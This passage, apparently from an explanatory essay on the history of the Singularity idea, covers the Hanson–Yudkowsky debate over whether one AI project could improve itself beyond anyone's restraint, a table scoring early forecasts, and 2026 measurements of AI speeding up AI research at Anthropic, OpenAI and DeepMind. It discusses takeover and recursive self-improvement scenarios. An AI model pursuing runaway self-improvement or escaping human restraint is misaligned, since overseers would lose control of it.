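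Yudkowsky's claim rules out a third state like the Golden Age. Vinge did expect even this civilisation to become something greater than human eventually, perhaps after 20,000 or 50,000 years. Yudkowsky might therefore be right in the very long run, but that would not have supported his argument in 2002 that people had to act within a few years.

For all these futures, Vinge advised setting up self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. He wanted the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, to fall at least tenfold first. He also favoured research into longer lives, because someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to care about what happens over that time.

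The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did not think the Singularity was impossible either. In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), he responded to a book by Kurzweil that predicted it for about 2045. He gave five reasons for working on other things:

- Researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would have to settle first.
- The further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover that it was the wrong one.
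- Other clever people were already thinking about the Singularity.
- If most civilisations grow until they destroy themselves, most people who ever live will find themselves near the end, as we may be now.
- His own work in AI had shown him an exciting field with a very long way to go.

Aaronson's guess "at gunpoint" was that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away, though he allowed for surprises. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build an AI for knowledge that it was difficult. He wrote that flight had looked fifty years off or impossible both when it was a hundred years away and when it was five years away.

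This is a strong objection to Aaronson's guess, but it applies equally to anyone who gives an early date. Yudkowsky accepted that people had "very poor ability to predict the timing one way or the other". Nine years earlier he had set dates for AI, nanotechnology and uploading.

### Could one project pull far ahead?

Yudkowsky's fear of a hostile AI assumed that AI would arrive and that one machine would improve too quickly for anyone else to restrain it. He and Hanson debated the second assumption in late 2008.

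Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it keeps the improvements to itself until it can "take over the world". Hanson asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the rate of economic growth.

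Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to a real UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few brilliant insights are seldom enough, because a tool also needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

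Yudkowsky thought the crucial difference was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. Engelbart's inventions helped his team work but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI could improve the mind that was making the improvements. He pointed to human brains as a precedent, because they had let one species take over the world.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what determines how far a winner gets ahead. The winner's lead grows if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if information leaks, or if competitors share standards or need one another's products. Hanson was encouraged by the history of farming and industry, in which ideas spread easily and no single group kept the whole advantage.

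So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Building a leading model has taken thousands of people, huge amounts of other people's writing and a long series of small improvements, and several companies have reached similar levels. But their models only recently became good enough to do much of the research themselves, so for most of this time there was little recursive self-improvement to observe.

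### Critics of the believers

Some critics have tried to explain why people find the Singularity attractive, which is a different question from whether it will happen. Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, argued on his blog in the 2000s that "superlative" talk about superintelligence and endless life was a secular version of religious promises. He thought this talk distracted people from political decisions about existing technologies.

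One of Carrico's readers recalled an SL4 member who wrote in 2004 that his attempts to code an AI had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas". As the reader remembered it, nobody on the list found this outrageous. A defender of the movement agreed that an amateur had almost no chance of building an AI over the holidays, but thought a serious project might build one. He added that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, so you can't tell from their reasons which of the two works.

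Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that Moravec and Kurzweil promised much the same things as ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, including perfect new bodies and escape from a flawed world. He also thought such promises helped researchers win prestige and money.

In 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a "bundle" of ideologies that includes transhumanism, Extropianism and Singularitarianism, and traced the bundle to early twentieth-century eugenics. Hughes had objected to this kind of grouping in a 2023 essay with Eli Sennesh. He had criticised the Extropians' libertarianism himself, but he thought the label lumped together people with very different politics. Apart from this history, Gebru and Torres argued that engineers can test a system built for a definite purpose, but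 nobody can specify all the conditions under which a machine meant to do everything has to be safe. Goertzel raised a similar difficulty in 2010 when he asked what a proof of Friendliness could mean.

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, argued in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that belief in the Singularity appeals to rich technologists because it turns every problem into one that their companies can solve. He also objected to forecasts that extend an exponential trend forever, since all such trends end. Hanson and More had made related points in 1998, and these points are better arguments against the Singularity than its believers' motives. But a trend can also end after AI has passed human ability.

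Social explanations can still show when agreement is weak evidence. If a hundred people learned their views from the same few essays, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached those views separately. In 1998 Vinge was unusually frank about his own motives. He suspected that he had taken up the subject because he hoped logic would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". He also noticed that Yudkowsky described the Singularity as both good and inevitable, and remarked that many successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

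### The forecasts against events

By December 2026, people can check many of the early dates.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more probably than not | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Undecided. AI exceeds people at some intellectual work but not all |
| Vinge, 1998: "biological" methods behind the most powerful systems by about 2008 to 2013, if the Singularity was coming | Roughly right. Large neural networks took off around 2012 |
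| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanowar before 2015, seed AI in 2020 | Wrong on both |
| The Institute, 2000: its own AI passes human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| Aaronson, 2008: human-level AI in centuries or millennia | Undecided, but looks far too late |

Yudkowsky's forecast of disaster is harder to score than the table suggests. He gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving, and events with a 30 per cent chance happen often. If someone else had given a 99 per cent chance of surviving until 2015, humanity's survival would be 3.3 times as probable on their forecast as on his (0.99/0.30). That is evidence for the more optimistic forecast, but not overwhelming evidence. Yudkowsky's forecast is also hard to score because nobody would have been left to record the disaster if it had happened.

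The state of nanotechnology is better evidence. Yudkowsky expected assemblers by about 2010, but nobody has built a general-purpose one. His forecast of the technology was therefore wrong, and the absence of attacks with it was not just luck. This removed the deadline that had justified his hurry to build AI, because in 2010 there were no such weapons for an AI to protect humanity from.

Vinge's forecast about methods has held up best. He asked what would have to change before AI could succeed, rather than extending a trend to a date, and he named something people could look for. Today's neural networks, which learn from examples, fit his description. The Age of Failed Dreams has not arrived, and demand for more powerful chips is enormous.

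### AI that speeds up AI research

In 1998, Hanson asked how much faster a smarter machine would make the next improvement. Nobody could measure this for most of the time since, but AI companies and outside evaluators have now begun to.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a small team inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team examined private data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

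That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

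METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If so, on a simple reading, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than the current 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

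If the pace doubled once and stayed there, the next three years would bring Anthropic six years' worth of progress at the old pace, which is not an intelligence explosion. If it doubled again every year, those three years would bring 4 + 8 + 16, or 28 years' worth. Nobody can tell from one measurement which of these is happening. To answer Hanson, METR would have to repeat its study and find out whether each gain in speed made the next one come sooner.

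Outsiders will find that hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could speed up other developers. In 2008, Hanson listed information leaks among the things that stop one competitor from getting far ahead. That protection will weaken if companies leave more of their research to AI and publish less of it.

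METR also reviewed what Anthropic told the public in August about the risks of automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. People may therefore not recognise a dangerous acceleration until some months after it begins.

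OpenAI has measured its own research in more detail. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

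Success rates vary widely around this average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Such differences limit the overall gain. If agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). In 1998, More made the same point about experiments that a fast mind would still have to wait for. OpenAI also expects bottlenecks to limit the overall pace.

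Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to a Decrypt article of October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Writing code faster may not speed up research much if the hard part is deciding what to try. The companies also measure progress differently, so their results are not directly comparable.

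The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a fairly long wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, ten years after the end of Vinge's range. But Erdil's disagreement with other forecasters is over years or decades, whereas Aaronson in 2008 was thinking of centuries.
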